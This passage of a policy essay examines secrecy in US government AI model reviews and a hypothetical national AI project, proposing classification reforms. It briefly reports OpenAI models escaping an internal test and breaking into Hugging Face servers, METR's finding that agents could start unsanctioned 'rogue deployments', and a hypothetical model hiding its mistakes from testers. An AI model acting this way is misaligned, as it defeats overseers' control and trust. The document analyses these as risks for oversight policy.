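Officials can also argue that a voluntary scheme needs some privacy to get started. Companies may speak more openly about their models' weaknesses in private, and officials may want to try the rules on a few models and revise them without defending every change in public. This is a fair argument for a short delay, but it weakens as the government applies the rules to more models.

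### Objections from both parties and from outside the room

Most of the critics in Congress wanted the government to test AI models but objected to how it was doing so. The five senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about dangerous capabilities. They asked for the standards it uses to restrict a model, its legal authority, the officials responsible, and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked how it tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They gave the administration 30 days to provide an unclassified answer, "with a classified annex if necessary". Publishing the framework in the same form, with a classified annex if needed, would have worked well.

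The senators also argued that unpredictable rules would push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the government's action against Anthropic. This is poor evidence, since many things can move a share price, but the worry is reasonable, because a hospital that builds its systems around an American model needs some idea of when the government might switch it off.

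Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House in June about the reported instruction to CAISI. He supported the NSA's role and took the threat of theft by foreign adversaries seriously. But he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because its earlier reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models and had given other researchers something to build on. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework's release.

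The main commercial complaint, stated in Stan's title, is that the largest developers knew the rules and had helped to shape them, while most open-source developers had not even seen a preview. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were also unhappy because they did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A small company can ask the government whether its own model is covered, but it cannot tell whether a larger rival got a more lenient answer.

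Protect Democracy's complaint mentions another group that may lose out, the independent programmers who maintain free software that much of the internet runs on. They have no obvious way to become trusted partners. If a bank gets early access to a model that finds flaws in their code, they may be among the last to hear about the flaws, even though they have to fix them. GOLD EAGLE is supposed to pass on such warnings, but the government has not released its terms either.

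Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) raised the possibility of favouritism. It argued that the administration had used its regulatory powers to play companies off against one another and had retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. The second charge has some basis, since earlier in 2026 the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". None of this shows that officials chose trusted partners unfairly, but officials who chose fairly cannot prove it while the criteria are secret.

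Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison is good, though it also slightly supports the government's case for secrecy. Bank supervisors publish their rules but generally keep their examinations of individual banks confidential. In a similar AI review, the government would publish the procedure and withhold the test results for individual models.

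Researchers wanted the framework for a different reason, which was to plan their own tests around the government's. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards failed, and two independent groups of evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy contrasted this with the government's silence. The evaluators could not tell whether the official review tests for this kind of failure, so they might duplicate its work or leave a gap that they assumed it had filled. The comparison is somewhat generous to OpenAI, which decided what to put in its own report, but it does show that people can discuss a serious security incident in detail soon afterwards. In October, the Federation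 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued more broadly that the country should not have to rely on faith in institutions for such important judgments about AI.

### How far the secrecy went

The narrow secret in this case was the NSA's tests, and perhaps the threshold. Fear of cheating and of foreign readers is a reason to withhold both, along with any passage of the framework that would reveal them and some of CAISI's findings about unreleased American models. It is not a reason to withhold the rest of the framework. There are separate, respectable reasons to withhold the partners' names and the lawyers' comments on the draft order.

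The framework is the best evidence here of secrecy spreading beyond its original reasons. Officials withheld all seven pages even though the order had not required them to, one of them had called the document unclassified, and the leaked contents are mostly procedural. I give this more weight than CAISI's missing reports because both the instruction and its effects are uncertain in that case.

The episode is only a partial guide to what a government would do with its own AI project. The models belong to private companies, which took part voluntarily and could talk to reporters. Nobody was trying to stop the theft of model weights, although the framework includes rules for guarding the models during a review. A state project would involve fewer outsiders and more information that the government could classify from the start.

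The government also had ways other than classification to keep material secret. It withheld the draft order solely as internal advice, and for the 28 messages it cited confidential company information and the 2015 law alongside classification. If a judge rejected every claim under Exemption 1, the government could still withhold all 30 records on other grounds. In August, before anyone had filed a request, officials chose not to publish the framework, and they needed no legal ground because no rule required them to publish it.

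Officials may have kept the framework private for reasons unrelated to the secret tests. Marcus points out that Trump loudly opposes regulating AI, and a published set of rules for reviewing models would look much like regulation. If that was the motive, officials would have kept the framework private even if the NSA's tests had been public, and the secrecy did not spread from the tests to the framework.

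A judge could settle part of this by reading the seven pages in private, which the Freedom of Information Act allows. If most of them describe the tests or the threshold, the government kept roughly the right material secret, and the official who called the document unclassified was careless. If they mostly set out deadlines, meetings and who signs what, the government has used a hacking test to justify keeping an administrative procedure secret.

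## Would secrecy for model weights spread to risk and policy decisions

The framework of 2026 applied to models that private companies had built. If the US government built its own advanced AI, it would hold the weights themselves, along with most of what anyone knew about the model's dangers. There is a fairly simple argument that secrecy would spread from one to the other:

1. Model weights deserve strong protection against theft.
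2. A US government AI project would protect them through the ordinary classification system.
3. That system often keeps information secret that its original reasons do not cover.
4. Nothing about AI would stop this from happening in an AI project.
5. The project's risk findings and policy decisions would therefore probably become secret, unless someone took specific steps to prevent it.

Secrecy for model weights would probably spread to risk and policy decisions, but this isn't certain, because the historical evidence is only that secrecy often spreads. The extra secrecy may or may not be a mistake, since some risk findings may deserve protection for reasons of their own.

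### What the project would know

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed a reporting system for a project under direct government control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Technical staff would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. A board would approve or block the training of new models. Employees could file formal dissents, and planners would prepare for emergencies such as theft of the model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

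The table gives rough answers for ten kinds of information that such a project would hold.

| Information | Would publishing it help someone steal or copy the model? | Could it help an adversary in another way? | Who might want it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, completely | Yes, a thief could remove the safeguards | Nearly everyone on the project |
| Training methods | Yes, a rival could build a similar model | Yes, by showing which research is worth pursuing | Scientists, and companies with a commercial stake |
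| Test methods | No | Yes, if someone trained a model to pass the tests | Testers |
| Test scores | No | Somewhat, by showing how far ahead the project is | Leaders who fear a race or public alarm |
| Incident reports | Only where they describe an open security gap | Sometimes, by showing how to make the model misbehave | The managers responsible |
| Risk assessments | Rarely | Yes, where they explain how to make a weapon | Leaders who want to carry on |
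| Thresholds for going ahead | No | Slightly, by showing when the project might pause | Leaders who may want to change them |
| Legal authority | No | Hardly at all | Officials whose authority is doubtful |
| Budget | No | Slightly, if it names suppliers that someone could sabotage | Officials who fear that Congress would cut it |
| Minutes of meetings | Only where they discuss methods or security | Yes, where they cover military or diplomatic plans | People who gave bad advice |

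Fear of theft is a good reason to hide the weights, the training methods and any passage that describes a gap in security. It doesn't justify hiding the test scores, the thresholds or the legal opinions. An official who wants to withhold those needs another reason and, judging by the third column, sometimes has one.

The legal opinions have the weakest claim to secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts, to concentrate AI development in one project. People disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. Publishing a legal opinion on the question would not help a spy copy a model, but an AI company might learn from it that it had grounds to sue.

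Hiding the total budget would also achieve little. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) wrote that everyone they consulted on the point agreed that a rival would notice the project's enormous energy use. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI security, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) might work.

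A single document can combine information from several rows of the table. Suppose testers find that the newest model conceals its mistakes from them. Their 12-page report spends two pages on the change in training that probably caused this, one page on a gap in the monitoring software, and nine pages on the evidence and the managers' decision to continue. The three pages on training and monitoring are sensitive, and they could keep the whole report from the public, just as a single paragraph about rain could keep the whole briefing on jammers secret.

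Even a sensible safety measure could make this worse. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling emergency warnings about dangerous capabilities on CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But its messages travel over a classified network, so a risk finding sent this way would be on that network before anyone had considered whether the public could see it.

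### Would the government classify the weights?

Few people dispute that the weights of the most capable models deserve strong protection. A RAND report on securing them calls them a "critical leverage point" because they embody large investments in data, computing and research. The best objection is that protection may fail anyway. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers.

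These are reasons to keep the most dangerous models off the internet, but losing the original file would still be harmful. Even the *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project to make nearly all AI research public, would keep the weights secret.

It is less certain that the government would rely on classification. A second RAND report describes alternatives, including compulsory security standards for developers of high-risk models and an industry body that certifies secure companies. Classification also faces a constitutional obstacle. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

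This matters a good deal for private research but much less for a government-controlled project. Staff would probably have to sign secrecy agreements to get the job, and the government would own or control what they wrote. The project would also use existing secrets. Harris and Harris point out that the standards for stopping spies from reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions are classified. They also think the project could be secure only if it worked with intelligence agencies from the beginning to disrupt rival projects. If so, many of its plans would mention covert operations, and staff would have to classify those passages no matter how they protected the weights.

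The plutonium reports and the telephone records support the premise that secrecy often outgrows its reasons, but the Smyth Report and civilian reactors are evidence that officials can sometimes keep it narrow. William Crowell also told Congress that officials classified advanced technology fairly accurately when it was new, as an AI project's technology would be. Nobody has measured how often secrecy about a technology spreads to decisions about it, so the record doesn't support a stronger claim than "often".

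### The edge of the file

The best reason to think secrecy would spread less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons is that model weights are a file. Nuclear secrecy covered ideas, which physicists could remember and which came up in thousands of documents. Nobody can memorise a large model's weights or needs to quote them in a memo. A project could protect the weights without classifying any documents, by keeping the file on a few machines, logging every attempt to read it and limiting how much data leaves the building.

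The AI 2040 plan includes a limit of this kind. Data could leave a research data centre at only about one megabyte per second. A file of size W leaving at a rate r takes a time of

W / r

According to AI Frontiers, weight files can run to terabytes. Over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to send and would use the entire connection throughout. A thief who hid it in 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than six years. The text of a 50-page risk report is perhaps 150 kilobytes and would take less than a second. Such a limit obstructs the theft of weights but not the release of documents, though the project would also have to monitor its traffic because 23 days is not very long.

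Protecting model weights might not require most staff to work in a secure building. RAND's researchers describe five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop the world's most capable spy agencies. Nevo said that even this level would not require the whole organisation to work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling intelligence secrets, because most AI laboratory work does not involve reading the full model's weights. Lawyers and many risk analysts could then work on ordinary networks, where their memos would not be secret by default.

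But the project would probably want to protect its training methods too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that these "algorithmic secrets" needed strong protection years before the weights did, because companies were already discovering the techniques that future models would use. He called for all research staff to work in a SCIF, with security clearances and constant monitoring. Harris and Harris warn that one expert can pass some of these secrets to another in a ten-minute conversation. Training methods are ideas, which makes them much more like nuclear knowledge than the weights are, and they come up in any serious discussion of why a model behaves as it does.

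The AI 2040 plan compares three ways of running AI research, all of which protect the weights. Its estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak are very rough, and it says they do not come from security experts.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress leaked | How informed public debate about safety would be |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | About 67% | Very |
| Researchers work inside a secure site, which releases redacted reports | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
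| Researchers and auditors cannot leave the site or send information out | About 14% | Not informed |

If these guesses are even roughly right, secrecy about risk depends more on how hard the project tries to guard its methods than on whether it guards its weights. It can guard the weights and still be almost completely open about danger. But to keep most of the methods from leaking, it would have to isolate the people who understand the danger best.

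Some policies fall between these extremes. Aschenbrenner himself thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the key details of any one breakthrough, though more would need the basic idea. A laboratory can also sometimes publish the fact about a method that matters for safety and leave out the rest. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR researcher, reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR's evaluators that the companies' models did not reason in "neuralese", a form of internal reasoning that people cannot read as English. This answer revealed nothing about how to build the models.

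### When the finding is the danger

Someone could agree that secrecy would spread to risk findings but argue that this would not be excessive. If an AI model does some steps in making a pathogen well, a report explaining which ones could help a terrorist who had never used the model.

*America's Superintelligence Project* contains a milder example. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two weaknesses that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable technology. The published report blacks out part of the description of one weakness, using marks of random length so that readers cannot guess the hidden words.

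Yet the readable part covers most of what the public would want to know. According to the researcher, staff had told managers about both weaknesses, and the company left them unaddressed for months. Readers learn that the company handled a serious risk badly, but not how to break in. A government project could publish its findings the same way and add the technical details after fixing the problem. Some flaws may have no fix for years, but officials could still say that a serious flaw existed and who had decided to continue despite it.

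Findings about the balance of power are harder to split into secret and public parts. The sentence "our model can now do most of the work of an AI researcher" has no technical details to black out, but publishing it might prompt China to speed up its own project or sabotage the American one. Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of how much one result can matter. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist then mismeasured graphite, and his colleagues, who had no published result to check his against, chose heavy water instead. On Aschenbrenner's account, that choice doomed their bomb project.

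A government AI project would produce some results like Fermi's, such as a discovery that a promising training method does not work. But although the United States wanted the German reactor to fail, it would not necessarily want a Chinese AI system to escape human control. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post, therefore argues that governments should keep their AI's abilities private but publish their methods for making it behave as intended, including the tests. The idea is attractive, but armies also prefer AI that follows orders, so some of these methods would have military value.

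### Who should see the risks

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the need for security alone in some sense required this. He presented it mainly as a prediction, though he also thought the alternatives were worse. He did not want to copy the Manhattan Project's secrecy in full. In a footnote, he noted that Congress and even the Vice President had not known about that project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. This would let more people in government ask about risks, but he proposed nothing similar for the public. He also admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what the checks and balances should be.

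Harris and Harris want both secrecy and accountability. They write that information relevant to major decisions "will have to be closely held to prevent damaging leaks", and they list Freedom of Information Act requests among the channels that could expose a data centre's secrets. But they also urge the United States to commit to as much transparency and oversight as it can, partly because allies would trust an accountable American project more than a Chinese one. They would protect whistleblowers and have overseers talk directly to researchers, since many people had told them that AI companies' policy teams filtered what the government heard.

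These positions are compatible if the closely held information consists of security plans, intelligence and technical methods. But "information relevant to major decisions" could also describe nearly every risk assessment, and a cautious official who put that phrase in a classification guide would make most assessments secret. The safeguards described in detail mostly help people inside the project or the government, who could still all make the same mistake.

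Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is the most worried that secrecy would spread to risk and policy decisions. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the project published in April 2025, he predicted that a company's leaders would hide the first AGI for months, for fear that the news would cause a public backlash, speed up competitors or lead to a shutdown. A few dozen people would try to determine whether it was trustworthy. Company leaders and a handful of officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He expected the White House to consult few outside experts, because each might leak.

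Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would set off a race, but he changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway. He now wants to keep the weights out of terrorists' hands while the public learns what the latest models can do. Under his proposal, companies would publish a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, and let employees criticise it publicly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to models still in internal use.

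The benefit he has in mind is that more readers would catch more mistakes. If n people each have a chance f of noticing a particular flaw in a safety case, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 30 insiders each have a 2 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 45 per cent. If 1,000 outsiders read a redacted version and each have only a 0.2 per cent chance, it is 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, and people with similar training tend to miss the same flaws, which would lower both results. The decision-makers would also have to listen. Still, having many more readers can make up for a good deal of missing detail.

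Kokotajlo plays down the risk of publishing a safety case by arguing that China would already know most of its contents from spying. This is plausible while security is poor, but less so as security improves, and he wants the weights to be secure. It also applies less to terrorists and smaller companies, which cannot spy as well as China. His stronger reply is that the arguments in a safety case would not help a rival go faster, which is true of many of them.

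By July 2026 his organisation had a new plan, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The accompanying transparency proposal would make training methods public as well as risk findings, but it depends on an agreement for the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres. Without that agreement, an American government would have little reason to give its methods away, so the narrower compromise of 2025 is more relevant to a national project.

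Others favour tiers of secrecy. Arnold, a political scientist, has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he argues for secrecy around riskier AI models. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose safety information, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

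Arnold's middle tier puts the boundary in about the right place, since it keeps secret what a thief could use and makes the evaluations public. For his top tier, he lists only models and methods as secrets, but he does not say whether the duty to disclose safety information would still apply. If it lapsed, the public would know least about the most dangerous models. Tiers based on the kind of information, like the rows of the table, would avoid this problem better than tiers based on how dangerous the model is.

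### What companies already withhold

A government project would replace an industry that already withholds much information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored leading AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, but established developers also disclosed less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

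Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and the effects of that use. Although details of data and computing could help a competitor copy a model, information about its effects on users could not. Companies' secrecy therefore also extends beyond what prevents copying, even without a classification system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in the disclosure of risk assessments and in whistleblowing policies at Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies.

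The leading companies have nevertheless let outsiders see and publish some sensitive findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. This alarming finding was public within months, and publishing it did not make the models' weights less secure.

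The companies could remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through without METR telling the public. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back.

A METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence describes how limits on sharing information hampered METR's work. METR had to show in advance that each question was connected to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could join the discussion. A government project that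 showed its risk findings only to a few cleared reviewers could expect the same problem.

Anthropic has also tried publishing a redacted report while an outsider checks the full text. It gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's reviewers also had access to five passages removed from the public version of a February 2026 risk report when they reviewed part of it for *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public then knows that someone independent has seen the missing text, but has to trust the reviewer's judgement.

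Moving this work into a government project would bring some advantages, because Congress can demand documents from an agency, inspectors general can investigate it, and the public can sue it under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies. But an employee who reveals a classified risk assessment risks prison, while one who reveals a company's assessment usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Aschenbrenner counts the power to threaten leakers with imprisonment among the government's advantages in guarding secrets.

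Secrecy would also change outside review. The four companies gave up any right to approve METR's final report as a whole, but reviewers with security clearances ordinarily have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it.

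## Rules that could keep secrecy narrow

Officials are unlikely to keep secrecy about an AI project narrow unless something makes them. Reformers have proposed rules that could make them do it, and the government has tried several.

### A closed list of secrets

Congress could list what may be secret and make everything else public. This would address the breadth of the present rules, under which an official can find an eligible subject for almost any document about technology. But the list would be narrow only if each entry were narrow. The Atomic Energy Act, the nearest precedent, covers all information concerning the design of atomic weapons, which includes much more than blueprints.

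The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform for Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Senators Gary Peters and John Cornyn, would have put into law the executive order's bans on classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but it did not set a closed list of what could be classified. Officials making original classification decisions would have had to write down the specific harm they expected. A task force would have had a year to define "damage to the national security", narrow the criteria for classification and plan the end of the Confidential level. Of the five officials who would have chosen its members, all but the Archivist lead departments or agencies that classify information, so the task force might well have defined damage loosely.

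Congress had already passed a milder law in December 2023. According to Defense One (2024), it provided for training in "sensible" classification and more staff for the Public Interest Declassification Board. The 2024 bill went to a committee on the day Peters introduced it and got no further, according to the tracking site CongressDocket. In September 2026 Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged Congress to build on the bill and put ISOO in charge of the task force. Putting ISOO in charge would be an improvement, since its job is to oversee classifiers.

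A list for an AI project could be short:

- model weights
- training methods that are not already public
- security gaps that engineers have not closed
- details that would help someone make a weapon
- test questions still in use
- intelligence sources and covert operations

Test scores, thresholds for going ahead, legal opinions and decisions to continue would then be public unless they revealed something on the list. The law would also have to restrict other grounds for withholding these records. In the dispute over the 2026 framework, the government had grounds besides classification for withholding all 30 records, so a law that limited only classification might have changed nothing.

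### Public text, secret annex

A single sensitive paragraph can keep a whole report secret. Staff can prevent this by writing the public and secret parts separately from the start.

Congress classifies only part of its intelligence spending legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a public bill that names the offices it would abolish and includes a section on labelling AI output used for targeting. Most of the dollar amounts are in a classified schedule, which goes to the President and the appropriations committees. Because of a 2010 law, the Director of National Intelligence disclosed the total request, $81.9 billion, in April 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

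Separating a document's sensitive passages from the rest is much harder years later than when the document is written, because a reviewer has to work out which passages are sensitive and why. Many reviewers withhold the whole document instead.

In an AI project, testers who found that a model was concealing its mistakes could write nine public pages and put the details of the training change and the gap in monitoring in a secret three-page annex. The project could forbid managers to act on a risk report until its public part was ready, except in emergencies. Authors might still put everything important in the annex, so someone outside the team would have to check that the public part stated the finding, the decision and who made it.

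### Expiry dates

Expiry dates deal with markings that outlast their reasons. They also make the slow spread of corrections less of a problem, because a marking can lapse without anyone opening the file.

In 2016 Congress set a 25-year limit on withholding records of internal deliberations under Exemption 5. Blanton told a House committee that this "really works", citing a draft history of the Bay of Pigs that the CIA had to release, which described a power struggle inside the agency. This is one document, but an AI project's minutes and draft decisions would raise the same issue.

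A deadline is weaker if the President can postpone it. The law on records of the Kennedy assassination required full disclosure by October 2017 unless the President authorised further delay, and Donald Trump, in his first term, and Joe Biden authorised delays. The 2024 bill would have ended classification after 50 years, with a few exemptions. The current executive order already has a similar limit, but a president could not repeal that limit alone if it were in a statute.

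Limits measured in decades would do little for AI, because people need to know about a model's dangers while it is in use. Blanton mentions a 1970 study that recommended a five-year limit for scientific and technical secrets, and even that would be too long for most risk findings. An AI project could use much shorter periods, such as these:

| Information | When secrecy ends |
|---|---|
| A security gap | When engineers close it, or after one year |
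| Test questions | When testers retire them, or after two years |
| Secret annex to a risk report | After one year, unless an outside reviewer renews it |
| Model weights | No fixed date |

The first two entries combine an event with a fixed date because the event might go unnoticed. The Department of Energy learned this from its own guides, and in 2012 it replaced "erratic declassification events" with fixed dates, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). A gap with no known fix might need a longer period, which the outside reviewer could grant.

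### Reviewing the guides

A broad or outdated classification guide can cause thousands of documents to be classified needlessly, so correcting one guide could do more good than correcting the markings on many individual documents. Obama's 2009 order required agencies to review their guides periodically. In the first review, which ended in 2012, 25 agencies examined 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869 (28 per cent) of them.

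It is hard to tell how much information this made public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fundamental Classification Review Yields Uncertain Results* pointed out that cancelling a guide changes nothing if its programme has ended or its contents also appear in another guide. The Department of Homeland Security (2012) reported a 39 per cent reduction in its 74 guides, but it had cancelled only 16, merged 11 into other guides and given two to other agencies.

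The Department of Defense's *Final Report* (2012) said the department had cancelled more than 400 classification guides. But the Joint Staff and two of the department's research and weapons agencies, DARPA and DTRA, reported that the review had declassified none of their information. DTRA explained that everything in its cancelled guides also appeared, properly classified, in current ones. The National Reconnaissance Office did declassify two categories of information, one being the identity of companies that built its satellites.

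A second review finished in 2017. The table combines the Pentagon's figures for 2012 with those in the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Review Cancels Some Obsolete Secrets* (2017).

| | Guides left after the 2012 review | Guides at the 2017 review | Guides cut in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 740 | 936 | 515 |
| Army | 345 | 486 | 77 |
| DARPA | 134 | 189 | 29 |

All three had more guides at the start of the second review than they had kept after the first. Some of the increase may be old guides that nobody had listed in 2012, since the Pentagon's inventory grew from 1,799 to 2,070 even during the first review. Still, the effects of a single clear-out do not seem to last.

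The number of guides is also a poor measure of how much is secret, because an agency could replace ten precise guides with one that covers everything. John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, had asked agencies to estimate how much information was no longer classified and how much future information would now go unclassified, but the Pentagon's report gave neither estimate.

An AI project might have only one classification guide. It should review the guide at least twice a year, because the project's technology would change quickly, and publish how many entries it removed, narrowed and added. People from outside the project should take part in the reviews, since the staff who wrote the guide are likely to think it is correct.

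### A body that can order release

Agencies usually decide whether to release their own secrets. In 1992 Congress made an exception for records of President Kennedy's assassination. The law created the Assassination Records Review Board, which described itself as "five private citizens granted unprecedented powers to require public release". The law presumed that the records should be public. An agency that wanted to delay release needed clear and convincing evidence that disclosure would cause one of five listed harms and that the harm outweighed the public interest. If the board ruled against the agency, the agency could appeal to the President.

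Under the executive order on classification, an official can usually justify secrecy by describing some plausible damage. A memorandum about one appeal, in the files of the Clinton Library, instead put the burden of proof on the FBI. It said the FBI had offered "no evidence whatsoever" that releasing thirty-year-old information would do harm and had only restated its own policies.

According to Blanton, this board and a similar one for Nazi war crimes forced the release of tens of millions of pages that would otherwise have stayed secret indefinitely. ISCAP usually rules against the agencies, which also shows that it helps to take the decision away from the office that owns the secret. But ISCAP mostly considers one document at a time, and Blanton saw little sign that agencies learned from its rulings. He wanted Congress to add outside members to ISCAP and let it release documents in batches.

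The Kennedy law still did not produce full disclosure. Mollman (2026), in *Read the new JFK assassination report in full*, reports that an order Trump signed in January 2025 led to the release of another 2,709 documents totaling nearly 100,000 pages. More than half of the documents came from the CIA. A House task force concluded in November 2026 that the law's requirement "has not yet been fully met", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report*. The National Archives could not locate over 300,000 folders of the Review Board's working papers.

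An outside body also depends on the agency to tell it what exists. According to the task force's report, CIA officer George Joannides had overseen a Cuban exile group that publicised the pro-Castro activities of Lee Harvey Oswald, Kennedy's accused killer. Joannides later became the agency's liaison to congressional investigators without telling them about his work with the group.

Congress has also recently tried using lawsuits to enforce disclosure. In early December 2026 it passed a bill to let survivors and state attorneys general sue over the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier accused of sex trafficking. An earlier law had ordered the files released, but the department was still withholding about three million pages. Harper concluded in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Congress passes stronger Epstein files bill to force DOJ compliance* that disclosure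 laws should never rely on an agency's good faith.

A board for an AI project would need members with clearances who did not work for the project. It would also need an automatic index of every risk report, incident and decision, so that managers could not hide a record by failing to tell the board about it. The board could publish a disputed record after 30 days unless the President overruled it in a signed public statement. The Kennedy board mostly judged papers that were decades old, while an AI board would judge information from the previous month. It would therefore need good technical staff, and its mistakes could do more harm.

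### Penalties, rewards and a safe harbour

The 2024 bill would also have changed the incentives for individual officials. Agencies would have had to look for employees who frequently or negligently overclassified, and remove the classifying authority of those who showed reckless disregard or a pattern of error. Employees who challenged needless secrecy could have received cash awards. A safe harbour would have protected employees who failed to mark something as secret if its status was ambiguous or the mistake was rare and not negligent.

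The earlier example of the rain finding suggests that the safe harbour would matter most. With those invented numbers, the official expects releasing it to cost her 0.03 × $400,000, or $12,000, and secrecy to cost her $520. Suppose random audits raise the chance of punishment for needless secrecy from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The penalty would still have to exceed $230,000 to change her choice, because

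($12,000 − $500) / 0.05 = $230,000

No agency is likely to fine an official that much for being too careful. But if a safe harbour limited her loss from a harmful release to $10,000, her expected cost of releasing the finding would fall to $300, and she would release it. The same protection could make her careless with a document that might cause a disaster, so an AI project should not extend it to model weights or weapon details.

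Awards for successful challenges would be a weak incentive while agencies judge challenges to their own markings. In 2017 agencies changed the marking in only 8 per cent of formal challenges, so a $1,000 award would have been worth about $80 per challenge on average. If an outside board accepted half of the challenges, the same award would be worth $500.

Harper would make senior leaders pay financial penalties if their agencies habitually overclassified. This makes sense because leaders, unlike junior analysts, can change guides and training. She also wants each agency to spend 10 per cent of its classification costs on declassification. That would have been about $1.8 billion, based on the government's 2017 estimate of $18.39 billion in classification costs. A weaker version in the 2024 bill only required the President to propose such spending.

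The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New bipartisan Senate bill seeks to reduce overclassification* praised much of the bill but objected that nobody could tell whether it worked, because nobody knows how many unnecessary secrets there are. Penalties for overclassification have the same problem, since an agency may punish only the few people whose mistakes happen to come to light unless auditors judge a random sample of documents.

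### Software that suggests markings

Software could help staff who copy markings because they are busy or whose guides contradict one another. Congress asked for such technology in the 2023 law, and Senator John Cornyn (2024) wrote the following June to ask what progress officials had made.

The Pentagon ordered a trial of an Air Force system called ACME on 5 October 2026. Lawrence reports that the department will begin a small deployment within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. The Air Force had admitted in an August notice that the existing process caused high error rates and frequent overclassification, and had left a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research group, thought automation could reduce misclassification but warned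 that it might also spread mistakes faster, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from a larger number of released documents.

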